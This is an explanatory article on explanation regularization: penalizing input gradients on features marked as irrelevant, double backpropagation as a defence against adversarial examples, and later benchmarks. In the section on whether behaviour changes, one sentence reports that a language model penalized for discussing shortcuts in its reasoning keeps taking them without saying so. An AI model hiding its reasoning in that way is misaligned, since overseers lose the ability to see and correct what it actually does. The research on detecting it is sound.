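# Explanation regularization at Harvard's DtAK Lab: "Right for the Right Reasons", gradient regularization and tree regularization

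## Why train a model on its explanations

Explanation regularization trains a machine learning model by penalizing bad reasons as well as wrong answers. Researchers at Harvard's Data to Actionable Knowledge (DtAK) Lab and their collaborators developed three versions of it in 2017 and 2018. All three are for neural networks, which pass their inputs through layers of adjustable numbers and are hard for people to interpret. A hospital project from the 1990s shows the problem that explanation regularization addresses.

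The project tested whether machine learning could help decide which pneumonia patients to admit. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how the models estimated each patient's probability of dying, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks did best. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method that adds up one weighted term per feature. AUC measures how well a model ranks the patients who died above those who lived, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The team still decided the networks were too risky to try on real patients.

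The team was alarmed by a rule from a different, less accurate model. A rule-learning program had learned from pneumonia records that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying, although doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later retelling, reports that when the team asked the project's doctors about the rule, they said it was probably a true pattern in the data. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that learned "low risk" from those records and recommended sending asthmatics home would have taken away the treatment that made their risk low.

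The team could have fixed the asthma problem by dropping the feature or retraining without the asthmatic patients. They gave up the networks because nobody could see what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women may have also received aggressive care, leading the networks to rate pregnancy as protective. The worry was reasonable. When Caruana and colleagues trained a newer, readable model on 14,199 of the project's patients, it learned the asthma pattern again and also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with a lower risk of death. They suspected that early or aggressive treatment explained those patterns too. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (2025) reported sudden jumps in estimated mortality in a 1989 pneumonia database and attributed them to doctors treating patients differently on either side of a threshold.

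Ordinary testing does not catch this sort of error. Developers usually train a model on part of their data and test it on the rest. But the asthmatics in the held-out records also went to intensive care, so the asthma rule scores well there. The score also does little to distinguish models that work in quite different ways. On the 14,199 patients, five methods ranging from logistic regression to large collections of decision trees all scored between 0.843 and 0.858 AUC, which gives little guidance about which would be safe to use.

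*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two situations. In the first, as with the pneumonia data, a misleading pattern improves held-out accuracy, so a model that ignores it loses some of that accuracy. In the second, which the paper calls underspecification, many models reach the same held-out score for different reasons, and training returns one of them more or less arbitrarily. D'Amour and colleagues found this in image recognition, language processing and medical prediction. Models that differed only in an arbitrary choice such as the random seed (the number that fixes a network's random starting point) scored alike on held-out data but diverged on tests built to probe their behavior. When a problem is underspecified, correcting a model's reasons may not lower its measured accuracy. With the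 pneumonia data it does, and the benefit appears only when conditions change.

### Loss, penalty and lambda

The pneumonia models are classifiers. A classifier takes a list of features, such as age, blood pressure and asthma, and returns a probability for each possible label, here death or survival. A neural network calculates these probabilities using a large set of numbers called weights, and training means finding weights that make a quantity called the loss small.

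The usual loss for classifiers is the cross-entropy, which for each training example is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the true label. The loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. The training program adds up the losses, calculates how the total would change if each weight moved a little, shifts all the weights in the direction that lowers the total, and repeats this thousands of times.

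Nothing in that total depends on why the model gave its answers. Regularization adds a second term that can depend on something other than the answers:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × penalty

Training minimizes the prediction loss plus λ (lambda) times the penalty, so λ sets the penalty's strength. Suppose network A has a prediction loss of 100 and a penalty of 50, while network B has a prediction loss of 102 and a penalty of 10. When λ is zero, A has the lower total. At 0.05 they tie at 102.5, and at any larger λ the total is lower for B, which predicts slightly worse but has much less of whatever the penalty measures. If λ is high enough, training will produce a network that gives plainly wrong answers because they reduce the penalty, so the choice of λ matters a lot in everything that follows.

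The standard penalties add up the squares of the weights (L2) or their absolute sizes (L1). Both favor simpler functions, which often helps, but neither contains any information about asthma. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, illustrates the problem with a borrowed story. A father on a motorway bridge with his son calls out whenever a sports car passes. After ten minutes the boy says he understands, then shouts "sports car" at an old red Beetle, because all the sports cars had been red. More cars might eventually have corrected him, but his father could have done so sooner by explaining what makes a sports car. Ross complains that machine learning systems ordinarily get only the labels, without that kind of explanation.

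### Ways of reading a model's reasons

Penalizing a model for bad reasons requires a way to extract its reasons. The simplest is the input gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each input feature. If a model's output is 3a − 2b, its input gradient is (3, −2), so raising a by 0.01 raises the output by 0.03.

In that example the gradient is the same everywhere, but in a neural network it varies from one input to the next. The same is true of a model whose output is a × b, where changing a has a large effect when b is large and none when b is zero. A known weakness of the input gradient is that it can be close to zero even for the features that determined the prediction. This happens far from the decision boundary, the line where a classifier switches from one label to another, because the network's predicted probabilities can be so close to 0 or 1 there that small changes to any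 feature barely affect them.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a tool that makes larger changes to the input. To explain how a classifier labeled a document, LIME produces thousands of variants with random words deleted and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, counting the variants closest to the original most heavily and using no more than, say, ten words. The output is a short list of words, each with a weight for or against the label. LIME doesn't need access to the classifier's internals, so it works on any kind of classifier. For images, it blanks out patches instead of deleting words.

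Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into atheism and Christianity and got 94% of held-out posts right. LIME showed that the classifier relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those came from the atheism group. The researchers also trained a version on data from which they had removed many such words by hand. It got 88.6% of held-out posts right, so someone choosing by held-out accuracy would have picked the original. But the cleaned version did better on a fresh collection of web pages about the two subjects, at 69.0% against 57.3% for the original.

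A decision tree is easier to read than either kind of explanation, because it is a complete model that a person can follow from top to bottom. It applies a series of yes-or-no tests. For example, it might test whether a patient's breathing rate is above 28, then whether the patient is over 70, and predict high risk if both are true. A tree can be a classifier itself, or it can explain another model if it is trained to reproduce that model's answers instead of the true labels. *Beyond Sparsity* (Wu, Hughes and colleagues, 2017) notes that Craven and Shavlik did this in 1996 with a neural network that had already been trained.

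A tree that imitates a network across a whole dataset is a global explanation, which describes the model's behavior in general. Input gradients and LIME's word lists are local explanations, each describing the model's behavior around one example. A feature that matters a lot overall may have no effect near a particular patient, and vice versa, so one good local explanation is weak evidence that the whole model is sound. Global explanations have limits too, since a tree small enough to read may disagree with the network on some patients.

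### From inspecting explanations to training on them

By 2017, people had decent tools for detecting when a model relied on bad reasons. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) open with the pneumonia case (they give the target as hospital readmission, though the pneumonia models predicted death) and object that such tools "cannot correct the problems they reveal". That is slightly too strong, because Ribeiro and colleagues had shown LIME's word lists to crowd workers with no training in machine learning, let them strike out words that looked irrelevant, and retrained the classifier without those words. After three rounds of under four minutes each, the classifiers did much better on the fresh web pages.

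Deleting a word from the data, however, removes it from every document, including any where it carried useful information. Deleting pixels makes little sense for images, because a pixel that shows snow in one photograph may show the wolf in another. Ross and colleagues add that people's annotations may be imprecise, which is a reason to discourage the model from using a feature rather than delete it.

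Earlier work had used people's reasons in training. In *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (2007), Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko had annotators label movie reviews as positive or negative and highlight the phrases that justified the label, which took most of them about twice as long. For each highlighted phrase, the researchers made a copy of the review without it and trained the classifier to be less confident about the copy than about the original. Accuracy at the largest training size rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. But the method doesn't use explanations of the classifier's own behavior, and Ross and colleagues saw this as the remaining gap. In their view, work of this kind was either tied to a particular domain or did not fully connect the explanations a model produces with the constraints placed on it.

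When Ross and colleagues presented "Right for the Right Reasons" in Melbourne in August 2017, they asked, "what do we do if the explanations are wrong?" Ordinary training computes the loss from the examples and their labels. They also used a table of human annotations marking which features should not matter, and added a penalty to the loss that grows when the model's explanation conflicts with those annotations. Training then lowers the prediction loss and this penalty together.

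Input gradients are a suitable explanation to train on partly because they are much faster to compute than LIME's explanations. LIME took up to three seconds to explain one prediction of a large random forest on a laptop, and about ten minutes for one prediction of Google's Inception image network. That is too slow for a training program that has to explain every example again at every pass through the data. Input gradients are also differentiable, so the program can calculate how a small change in each weight would alter the explanation, which it needs to do to reduce the penalty.

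Ross and colleagues reason that if explanations faithfully describe what a model does, then forcing them to match expert knowledge should bring the model's behavior into line as well. Most possible objections to explanation regularization concern whether the explanations are faithful. An input gradient describes the model's behavior exactly, but only for tiny changes to the input. A network's output could in principle be flat around every training example and jump somewhere in between, in which case its gradients would show no reliance on the forbidden feature even though the network still used it. Experiments are needed to determine whether real networks do this.

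Finale Doshi-Velez, a professor of computer science at Harvard, leads the DtAK lab, which works on probabilistic methods, decision-making and interpretability, with health among its main applications. Andrew Ross, a master's student under Doshi-Velez, set out "explanation regularization" as a general strategy in a 2018 thesis. Michael Hughes, also at Harvard then, co-wrote two of the three papers. Mike Wu of Stanford led the paper on decision trees, and the co-authors included Sonali Parbhoo and Volker Roth of the University of Basel and Maurizio Zazzi of the University of Siena.

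*Right for the Right Reasons* (IJCAI 2017) penalizes input gradients on features that people have marked as irrelevant. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Ross and Doshi-Velez, 2017; presented at AAAI 2018) does not use these marks and penalizes sensitivity to every input. It revives a 1992 technique called double backpropagation as a defense against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. Also at AAAI 2018, Wu and colleagues moved from local explanations to a global one by penalizing networks that a small decision tree cannot approximate. Their goal was simulability, the degree to which a person can work through a model's calculation by hand in reasonable time.

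## Penalizing reliance on features marked as irrelevant

Training a network on its explanations requires someone to decide which explanations are wrong. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, people do this with an annotation mask, a table A with a row for every training example and a column for every feature. An entry of 1 means the feature should not matter for that example, and a 0 means the network may use it. In a set of chest x-rays, the mask might cover a hospital's tag in the top corner of one image and the bottom corner of the next. Rows can be all zeros, so annotators don't have to mark every example.

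### The loss, term by term

Ross and colleagues train the network to minimize this loss:

L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ × ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

Here n indexes examples, j indexes features and k indexes labels. The network assigns probability ŷₙₖ to label k for example n, and yₙₖ is 1 if k is the true label and 0 otherwise. The θᵢ are the network's weights. The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy, and the last is the L2 penalty, also known as weight decay.

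Only the middle term is new. For each example, the training program adds up the log probabilities of all the labels and calculates how fast that sum changes with each feature. It then squares the rates for the masked features and adds them up. Ross and colleagues chose log probabilities because they worked best in practice. Summing over all the labels was slightly more stable than using only the predicted label.

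Suppose a model has two labels and two features, with weights (0.1, 0.3), and turns its score into a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−score). For the input (1, 1), the score is 0.4 and the probability p of label 1 is 0.599. If label 1 is correct, the cross-entropy is −ln 0.599, or 0.513. If the mask marks feature 2 as irrelevant, the penalty depends on how the sum of the two labels' log probabilities changes with that feature. The sum changes with the score at a rate of 1 − 2p, or −0.197, and the score changes with feature 2 at a rate of 0.3. The masked gradient is therefore −0.197 × 0.3 = −0.059, and its square is 0.0035. The penalty is λ₁ times this square, so λ₁ would have to be about 146 for the penalty to equal the cross-entropy.

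A model with weights (0.4, 0) gives this input exactly the same probability, and its penalty is zero. Training can therefore shift the model's reliance from feature 2 to feature 1 without changing the prediction. Using logarithms also keeps the penalty useful when the model is confident. If larger inputs made the original model 99% sure, the gradient of the probability with respect to feature 2 would be only 0.003, and a penalty on it would be close to zero. The gradient of the summed logarithms would be −0.294. However, this gradient is zero at p = 0.5 whatever the weights are, so the penalty can't detect reliance on feature 2 there.

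The method penalizes gradients on irrelevant features, where the target is zero, instead of rewarding large gradients on relevant ones. Ross and colleagues point out that gradients on relevant features often should be small, because far from the decision boundary a slight change to even a relevant feature shouldn't affect the answer. No one knows in advance how large these gradients should be, either.

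The usual way of choosing a penalty strength can fail for λ₁. Developers normally try several values and keep the one with the best accuracy on a validation set, which is data held back from training. If that set contains the same confound as the training set, this favors a network that relies on the confound. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the cross-entropy and the explanation penalty are about the same size. In their tests, accuracy on unconfounded data also peaked there, and making λ₁ ten times larger or smaller made little difference. At much higher values, the network does no better than guessing. They set λ₁ to 1,000 in most experiments.

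### Experiments with planted confounds

The clearest test used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Ross and colleagues added a small gray square to a random corner of each image. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network scored 96% on the unaltered test digits but only 55% on this version, called Decoy MNIST, despite getting 99.6% of the training images right. When the mask marked the squares as irrelevant, the network was as accurate as on unaltered MNIST.

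For Iris-Cancer, the researchers joined four measurements of iris flowers to 30 measurements of breast tumors in only 100 examples, so that either set could predict the label. Across 350 random splits of the data, an ordinary network averaged 92% accuracy on test data, but only 81% when the researchers removed the flower measurements from the test set. Networks penalized for relying on those four measurements scored almost the same with and without them.

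Experiments on a third dataset, Toy Color, measured how much annotation the method needs. Its five-by-five images could be classified by either of two rules: whether the four corners matched, or whether the three pixels in the top middle all differed. Networks trained normally always learned the corner rule. Marking the corners as irrelevant made the network learn the other rule, but this took about 1,000 annotated examples, or 5% of the data. With fewer annotations or a weaker penalty, the network often used a mixture of the two rules. Just 50 annotated examples were enough if every batch (the small group of examples used for each weight update) included them.

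Masks also sometimes let the network learn from less data. When Ross and colleagues penalized every pixel except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without a mask. Penalizing only the corners had the opposite effect on small datasets, perhaps because the remaining rule was harder to learn.

These are strong results on easy problems. The researchers planted the confounds, so they knew exactly where to put the masks, and the networks had only two hidden layers, of 50 and 30 units. The paper also used newsgroup posts, which contain natural confounds, but reported no results from masking them. Planted confounds are still common in this field. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025), for example, tests its method on photographs of foxes, cats and birds with squares added.

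### Finding another explanation

To make a useful mask, someone has to know which features to mark. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, notes that many techniques for stopping models from using confounds have this requirement. Ross and colleagues proposed a method that avoids it, called "find another explanation". They train a network with an empty mask and record the features with the largest gradients for each example, usually 2 to 5% of them. Those features become the mask for a second network, which has to find a different way to predict the labels. The features with the largest gradients in the second network are added to the mask for a third, and so on. An expert can then compare the networks and choose the one with the most sensible reasons.

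On Toy Color, the second network learned the top-middle rule without any human annotation, and the third was not accurate because there were only two rules to learn. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition was enough to recover ordinary accuracy. On Iris-Cancer, later networks did worse on the training data and better on the test data, which is consistent with their having stopped using the Iris features. But the procedure was unstable. Some of the last Decoy MNIST networks went back to using the gray squares, very large values of λ₁ gave erratic results, and test accuracy on the newsgroup posts fluctuated.

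In the 2018 thesis, Ross explains one cause of failure with an example in which both features are positive in one class and negative in the other. Either feature alone would separate the classes, so there are two distinct rules to find. But the first network draws a diagonal boundary that uses both features, and the mask immediately fills with ones. The next network is then penalized for using either feature, so the penalty does not favor either rule. Ross's remedy was to train the networks simultaneously and penalize them for having similar gradients.

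The lab developed this into a method for training ensembles, groups of models that make predictions together. In *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models* (2019), Ross, Pan and colleagues penalized the squared cosine of the angle between two networks' input gradients, which is zero when the gradients are at right angles. They trained on the half of each dataset closest to its center and tested on the outlying half. On radar data from the ionosphere, the ensemble's AUC was 0.96, compared with 0.87 for networks that differed only in their random starting points. On a mushroom dataset, it was 0.96 compared with 0.92. On three other datasets, the gain was at most 0.01. They chose penalty strengths using validation examples from the outlying half, which would not be possible if the change in conditions were unknown.

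Gradients at right angles don't guarantee that one of the networks avoids the confound. For example, gradients of (3, −2) and (2, 3) are at right angles, but both networks depend on both features. The method produces more varied candidates, but someone still has to identify a good one.

### Penalizing contributions instead of gradients

*Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2020) also penalizes explanations, but it replaces the input gradient. Its method, contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP), follows a chosen group of features through the network layer by layer and splits the final score into the group's contribution and the contribution of everything else. The penalty is the gap between the group's contribution and a target, which is zero for an irrelevant group. CDEP can therefore penalize combinations of features as well as single ones. It also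 needs less memory than penalizing the input gradient, which requires calculating the gradient of a gradient.

Rieger and colleagues tested CDEP on a naturally occurring confound. In a public collection of skin images, about half of the benign lesions appear next to a colorful patch, and none of the cancers do. The researchers located the patches automatically by color and penalized a large pretrained image network for using them. On test images without patches, ordinary training gave an AUC of 0.87, CDEP 0.89 and the 2017 gradient penalty 0.75. The gradient penalty did poorly, but memory limits had forced the researchers to run it in small batches with little tuning. The gain from CDEP was small, and leaving the patched images out of the training data gave 0.88.

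In a separate team's test on Decoy MNIST, the gradient penalty reached 99.0% accuracy, compared with 97.2% for CDEP and 60.1% for ordinary training, which confirmed the original result. The penalty failed when the team colored each training digit according to its label and inverted the colors for testing. It scored 0.2%, the same as ordinary training, while CDEP scored 31.0%. The confounding color occupies the same pixels as the digit, so no mask can cover the color without also covering the shape.

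### Testing what the network does when the features change

Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, object to penalties on local explanations in general. The 2017 loss makes the network insensitive to small changes in the masked features only at the training examples. When they trained a small network on two-dimensional data with one feature masked, the decision boundary ignored that feature near each training point but curved elsewhere. Strong weight decay straightened it. They also proved, for a simpler class of models, that a zero gradient at every training point controls behavior elsewhere only if the whole function is very smooth. Too much smoothing can hurt, because it also weakens the network's response to the features it should use.

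Heo and colleagues' alternative uses the mask to decide which features to alter. During training, a search looks for the change to the masked features that most increases the loss, and the network learns to give the right answer despite that change. This directly tests whether the network relies on those features, over changes of a chosen size. However, the search becomes harder as the number of masked features grows and may miss the changes that most increase the loss, so they also tried combining this method with the gradient penalty.

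They compared the methods on four datasets with known confounds. In their version of Decoy MNIST, which was much harder than the original, the decoy filled half of the image and randomly swapped sides with the digit. In the plant dataset, networks had learned to spot diseased leaves partly from the laboratory background. For a small set of everyday photographs, they measured how little each network depended on the irrelevant regions, and the combination did best. For the other three datasets, the table gives each method's accuracy, in percent, on the group of test images it classified worst.

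| Training method | Harder Decoy MNIST | Plant leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| CDEP | 10.0 | 54.2 | 60.9 |
| Worst-case changes | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| Worst-case changes and gradient penalty | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |

The gradient penalty beat ordinary training on all three datasets in the table, and on the decoys the combination did far better than either part alone. CDEP's advantage over the gradient penalty mostly disappeared. Heo and colleagues suggest that CDEP may have done worse than in the 2020 paper because they used a different network and accuracy measure. This is a reason not to rely much on any single ranking of these methods.

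In the skin lesion experiment, the gradient penalty raised accuracy on benign lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 67.1% but lowered accuracy on cancers from 79.6% to 63.2%. The combined method lowered cancer accuracy to 70.4%. Missing a cancer is usually worse than a false alarm, a difference the mask doesn't encode, so a clinic might well prefer the ordinary network.

In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) returned to penalizing gradients, but tried to cover the gaps between training points. They penalize the largest masked gradient anywhere in a small region around each example. Finding it exactly is impractical, so they approximate it by random sampling, searching, or calculating an upper bound. They report an average accuracy gain of about six percentage points over earlier methods, on networks as large as BERT, a 2018 language model that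 is tiny by current standards. Masks on 20% of the training examples were enough.

Masks may not be the best form of instruction when examples of the right behavior are available. Surner, Khelil and Bothmann (2025), in *Invariance Pair Guidance*, used a dataset in which every waterbird in the training images appears over water and every landbird over land. Accuracy on the worst group was 37.9% with ordinary training, 56.1% with the best of three penalties on explanations that fell outside a box around the bird, and 86.3% when the network was trained to treat both images alike in 124 pairs showing the same bird on different backgrounds. When the task was reversed, so that the network had to classify the background and ignore the bird, the same penalty reached 56.5%, compared with 62.7% for ordinary training and 86.7% for the pairs. The pairs contain more information than a mask, though, because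 they show the network the combinations missing from its training data.

### Text classifiers

Work on text often goes further than the 2017 method by using a penalty to push the model's explanation toward words that annotators marked as justifying the label. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) tested whether this makes a classifier rely on the marked words. They trained a language model to classify film reviews as positive or negative, applied the penalty to one kind of explanation, and then examined the model with other kinds not used in training. They repeated each experiment with 15 random seeds.

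One penalty applied to the attention weights in the model's top layer, which describe how much each word draws on the others there. Ferreira and colleagues scored how well an explanation ranked the marked words above the rest, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The score for the penalized explanation rose from 35.6 to 78.6. The score for an explanation that traces each word's contribution through the whole model barely changed, from 58.5 to 58.4, and the score for another explanation rose from 59.0 to 64.5. Average accuracy on reviews from other sources rose slightly, but apparently not because the model relied more on the marked words.

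A penalty closer to the 2017 one, based on the gradient multiplied by the input, barely changed even its own explanation (50.7 to 53.8). The researchers then required the explanation penalty to be close to its minimum. With explanations that cover the whole model, this did increase reliance on the marked words by every measure, but the classifiers got worse. On one dataset of longer film reviews, the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, fell from 91.0 to 75.8 with the gradient-based penalty.

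The study covers one model and one task, and not all the failures it reports apply to masks. Words that annotators leave unmarked in a film review may still be useful evidence, so forcing a model to ignore them can discard real information, whereas a gray square in the corner of a digit image contains none. Ross and colleagues' decision to penalize only features that someone has positively identified as irrelevant therefore looks wise.

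### Whether the behavior changes too

The main objection to explanation regularization is that a penalty may change a model's explanation without changing its behavior. Research has shown that one can change without the other. A similar problem occurs in language models, though it involves written reasoning rather than gradients. A model penalized for discussing shortcuts in its reasoning can keep taking them without mentioning them.

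An input gradient is more closely tied to behavior than written reasoning is, because the training program calculates it from the same weights that produce the prediction. Ross argues that the experiments with confounded data show that the penalty changes why a network makes its predictions. Decoy MNIST supports this, because a network that still relied on the gray squares would have failed when their shades became random.

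But the gradient describes only how the model's output responds to small changes in the input, and replacing the lake behind a bird with a forest is a large change.

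## Penalizing sensitivity to every input

An adversarial example fools a network through small changes to its input, the kind of change that an input gradient describes. These changes can be too slight for a person to notice. They can also cover the whole image, including the parts the network should use, so an annotation mask offers little protection. Ross and Doshi-Velez therefore penalized the network's sensitivity to every feature.

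### Why smaller gradients should help

The simplest attack they tested was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in 2014. The attacker calculates how the loss changes with each feature, then moves every feature by the same amount ε (epsilon) in whichever direction raises the loss:

altered input = x + ε × sign(∂loss/∂x)

For small changes, the loss rises by roughly the sum of each feature's gradient times its change. If no feature may move by more than ε, the largest possible rise is therefore

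rise in loss ≈ ε × Σⱼ |∂loss/∂xⱼ|

FGSM achieves this because it moves every feature as far as the limit allows in the direction that raises the loss. Take the earlier model with weights (0.1, 0.3) and input (1, 1), where label 1 is correct. Its loss gradient is (−0.040, −0.120), whose absolute values sum to 0.160. With ε = 0.1, the formula predicts a rise of 0.016. Lowering both features to 0.9 raises the loss by that much, from 0.513 to 0.529.

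With two features the damage is slight. But a color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features. If the gradients averaged only 0.01 in size, changing each feature by 0.01 would raise the loss by about 15, which is enough to reduce the probability of the true label from near certainty to below one in a million. Making the gradients smaller reduces the damage in proportion, at least when ε is small enough that the gradient stays roughly constant over the change.

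### Double backpropagation

Drucker and Le Cun proposed penalizing these gradients in 1992, to help networks generalize. Ross and Doshi-Velez used their method with the cross-entropy loss:

L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ Σₙ Σⱼ (∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ −yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ)²

Backpropagation, the standard way to calculate gradients, works backward through a network's layers. Double backpropagation does this once to get the input gradients and again to find how they change with the weights.

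Double backpropagation is almost the 2017 loss with every feature masked, but it uses the gradient of only the true label's log probability, while the 2017 penalty sums the log probabilities over all labels. In a two-label model where the true label has probability p, the 2017 gradient is the weights times 1 − 2p, and the double backpropagation gradient is the weights times −(1 − p). Those factors have sizes 0.98 and 0.01 at p = 0.99, and 0 and 0.5 at p = 0.5. Double backpropagation therefore acts mainly on examples that the network gets wrong or classifies with low confidence. It gave slightly better accuracy under FGSM than the summed version, which sometimes destabilized training.

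Both versions add up squared gradients, although absolute values follow more directly from the first-order argument. When Ross compared squared and absolute values on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs, absolute values gave a better defense against FGSM.

### Two kinds of attack, two results

The 2018 experiments used small convolutional networks, which scan images for local patterns, on three datasets: MNIST digits, house numbers from street photographs (SVHN), and letters in assorted typefaces (notMNIST). They compared gradient regularization with two other defenses, adversarial training and defensive distillation. Adversarial training adds adversarial examples to the training data, here FGSM examples with ε at 0.3. Defensive distillation trains a network twice, the second time on the probabilities predicted by the first version instead of the true labels.

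The gradient penalty did best against transferred examples, which an attacker makes using one network and tries on another. On all three datasets, the regularized networks generally kept the highest accuracy when ε was large. Adversarial training was sometimes slightly better for ε up to 0.3, the strength it used.

Direct attacks on the regularized networks worked better. These networks still held up better than undefended ones, but as ε grew, their accuracy fell faster than that of adversarially trained networks. The paper's conclusion that the penalty helps "as much or more than adversarial training" is therefore too generous. In his thesis a few months later, Ross ranks the penalty slightly ahead of adversarial training on transferred examples and somewhat behind it on direct attacks.

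Transferred examples matter when an attacker cannot inspect the target network and has to make them on a substitute. But the attacker could train the substitute with the gradient penalty too, and examples made that way fooled every network in the study, including the regularized ones. Their success is evidence that the penalty was not merely hiding the gradients from the attack. Distillation did hide them on MNIST and notMNIST, where the distilled networks' gradients were so close to zero that FGSM usually left the image unchanged. The apparent protection disappeared when the examples came from another network.

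Each training batch took slightly more than twice as long with the penalty as without it, compared with about three times as long for adversarial training.

### Asking people about the mistakes

Some altered images looked like the attacker's target digit, so it seemed wrong to count the network's predictions on them as errors. Ross and Doshi-Velez ran a pilot study in which 11 people each saw 30 altered digits and named the labels they found most and second-most plausible. The MNIST images came from an attack that changes a few pixels at a time until the network predicts a chosen target. The SVHN images came from an attack that takes repeated small gradient steps toward the target. Every image had fooled its network.

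On MNIST, people thought 16.4% of the regularized network's images looked most like their target, compared with 2.0% for the normal network. They judged 41.8% of its mistakes reasonable, compared with 26.0%. On SVHN, the regularized network again scored higher, with 46.3% against 40.0% for resemblance to the target and 81.5% against 63.3% for reasonable mistakes. The p-values for the difference in unreasonable mistakes were 0.07 on MNIST and 0.08 on SVHN, both above the usual 0.05 threshold. The definition of a reasonable mistake was also generous, because it included any image the participant found unrecognizable.

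The results were in the direction the researchers expected, but they are weak evidence. The study left out adversarial training, the main competing method. Its regularized networks also used the summed-log-probability penalty and a shorter training run, so they differed from the networks in the main robustness tests.

### What the 2018 tests could not show

FGSM takes a single step, and a network can learn to resist that step while remaining vulnerable to a more careful search. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that many defenses relied on gradients that were unhelpful to attackers and failed against stronger attacks. Researchers now generally test defenses with AutoAttack, a fixed collection of attacks, some of which don't use gradients.

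The 2018 version of adversarial training was also a weak baseline. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), networks trained on FGSM examples classified 84.89% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, but 0.00% under AutoAttack with ε at 8/255. Matching FGSM training is therefore weak evidence of how the penalty compares with adversarial training that uses several attack steps. Results on small images of digits and letters are also weak evidence of how the penalty would perform on photographs.

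### The penalty on ImageNet

Later attempts to make gradient penalties competitive on large datasets mostly failed. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) reported much better results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The penalty was ε times the sum of the absolute gradients, which is the first-order estimate of how much an attack can raise the loss. The network was a Swin Transformer, a modern image network, that had already been trained in the ordinary way. The table gives its accuracy in percent on unaltered images and under AutoAttack.

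| Training method | Unaltered | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 |
| Adversarial training | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 |

The penalty achieved about 92% of adversarial training's robust accuracy at the standard strength of 4/255, without training the network on any adversarial examples. It took about 60% of the computing time, at 1.85 seconds per batch compared with 2.94 for adversarial training and 0.75 for ordinary training.

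The improvement seems to come mainly from the activation function, the operation that each unit of a network applies to its input. The usual choice used to be ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its graph has a corner at zero, so the network's input gradient can jump when a small change in the weights switches a unit on or off. These jumps make it hard to reduce the gradient in small steps during training. Modern transformers mostly use smooth functions such as GeLU.

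Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested this by changing only the activation function in ResNet-50, an older kind of network. With the gradient penalty, robust accuracy was 6.82% with ReLU and 30.00% with GeLU. With adversarial training, it was similar for both, at 31.60% and 32.64%. Training with the gradient penalty collapsed unless it began with very small steps and used an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight, which may explain some of the earlier failures.

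This result is more convincing than the 2018 one because the attacks were stronger and the researchers checked for hidden gradients. Doubling the number of attack steps reduced accuracy by only 0.02 points. Examples transferred from the adversarially trained network reduced accuracy less than direct attacks did, whereas with hidden gradients they would tend to reduce it more.

The remaining gap in accuracy reflects the weakness that Heo and colleagues identified in masked penalties. The two networks had gradients of similar size at the original images, but a short distance away, in the direction of an attack, the gradients grew faster in the network trained with the penalty. Adversarial training does better because it also trains on the points an attack reaches. The gap widened as ε increased but stayed below ten points.

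### The current records

The best results still come from adversarial training. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard, the top CIFAR-10 network classifies 73.71% of images correctly at ε = 8/255, after adversarial training with 300 million extra synthetic images. A 2019 method that penalizes curvature (how quickly the gradient itself changes) scores 38.50%. A 2020 defense that regularizes input derivatives in another way scores 0.26%, so this family of methods does not offer reliable protection.

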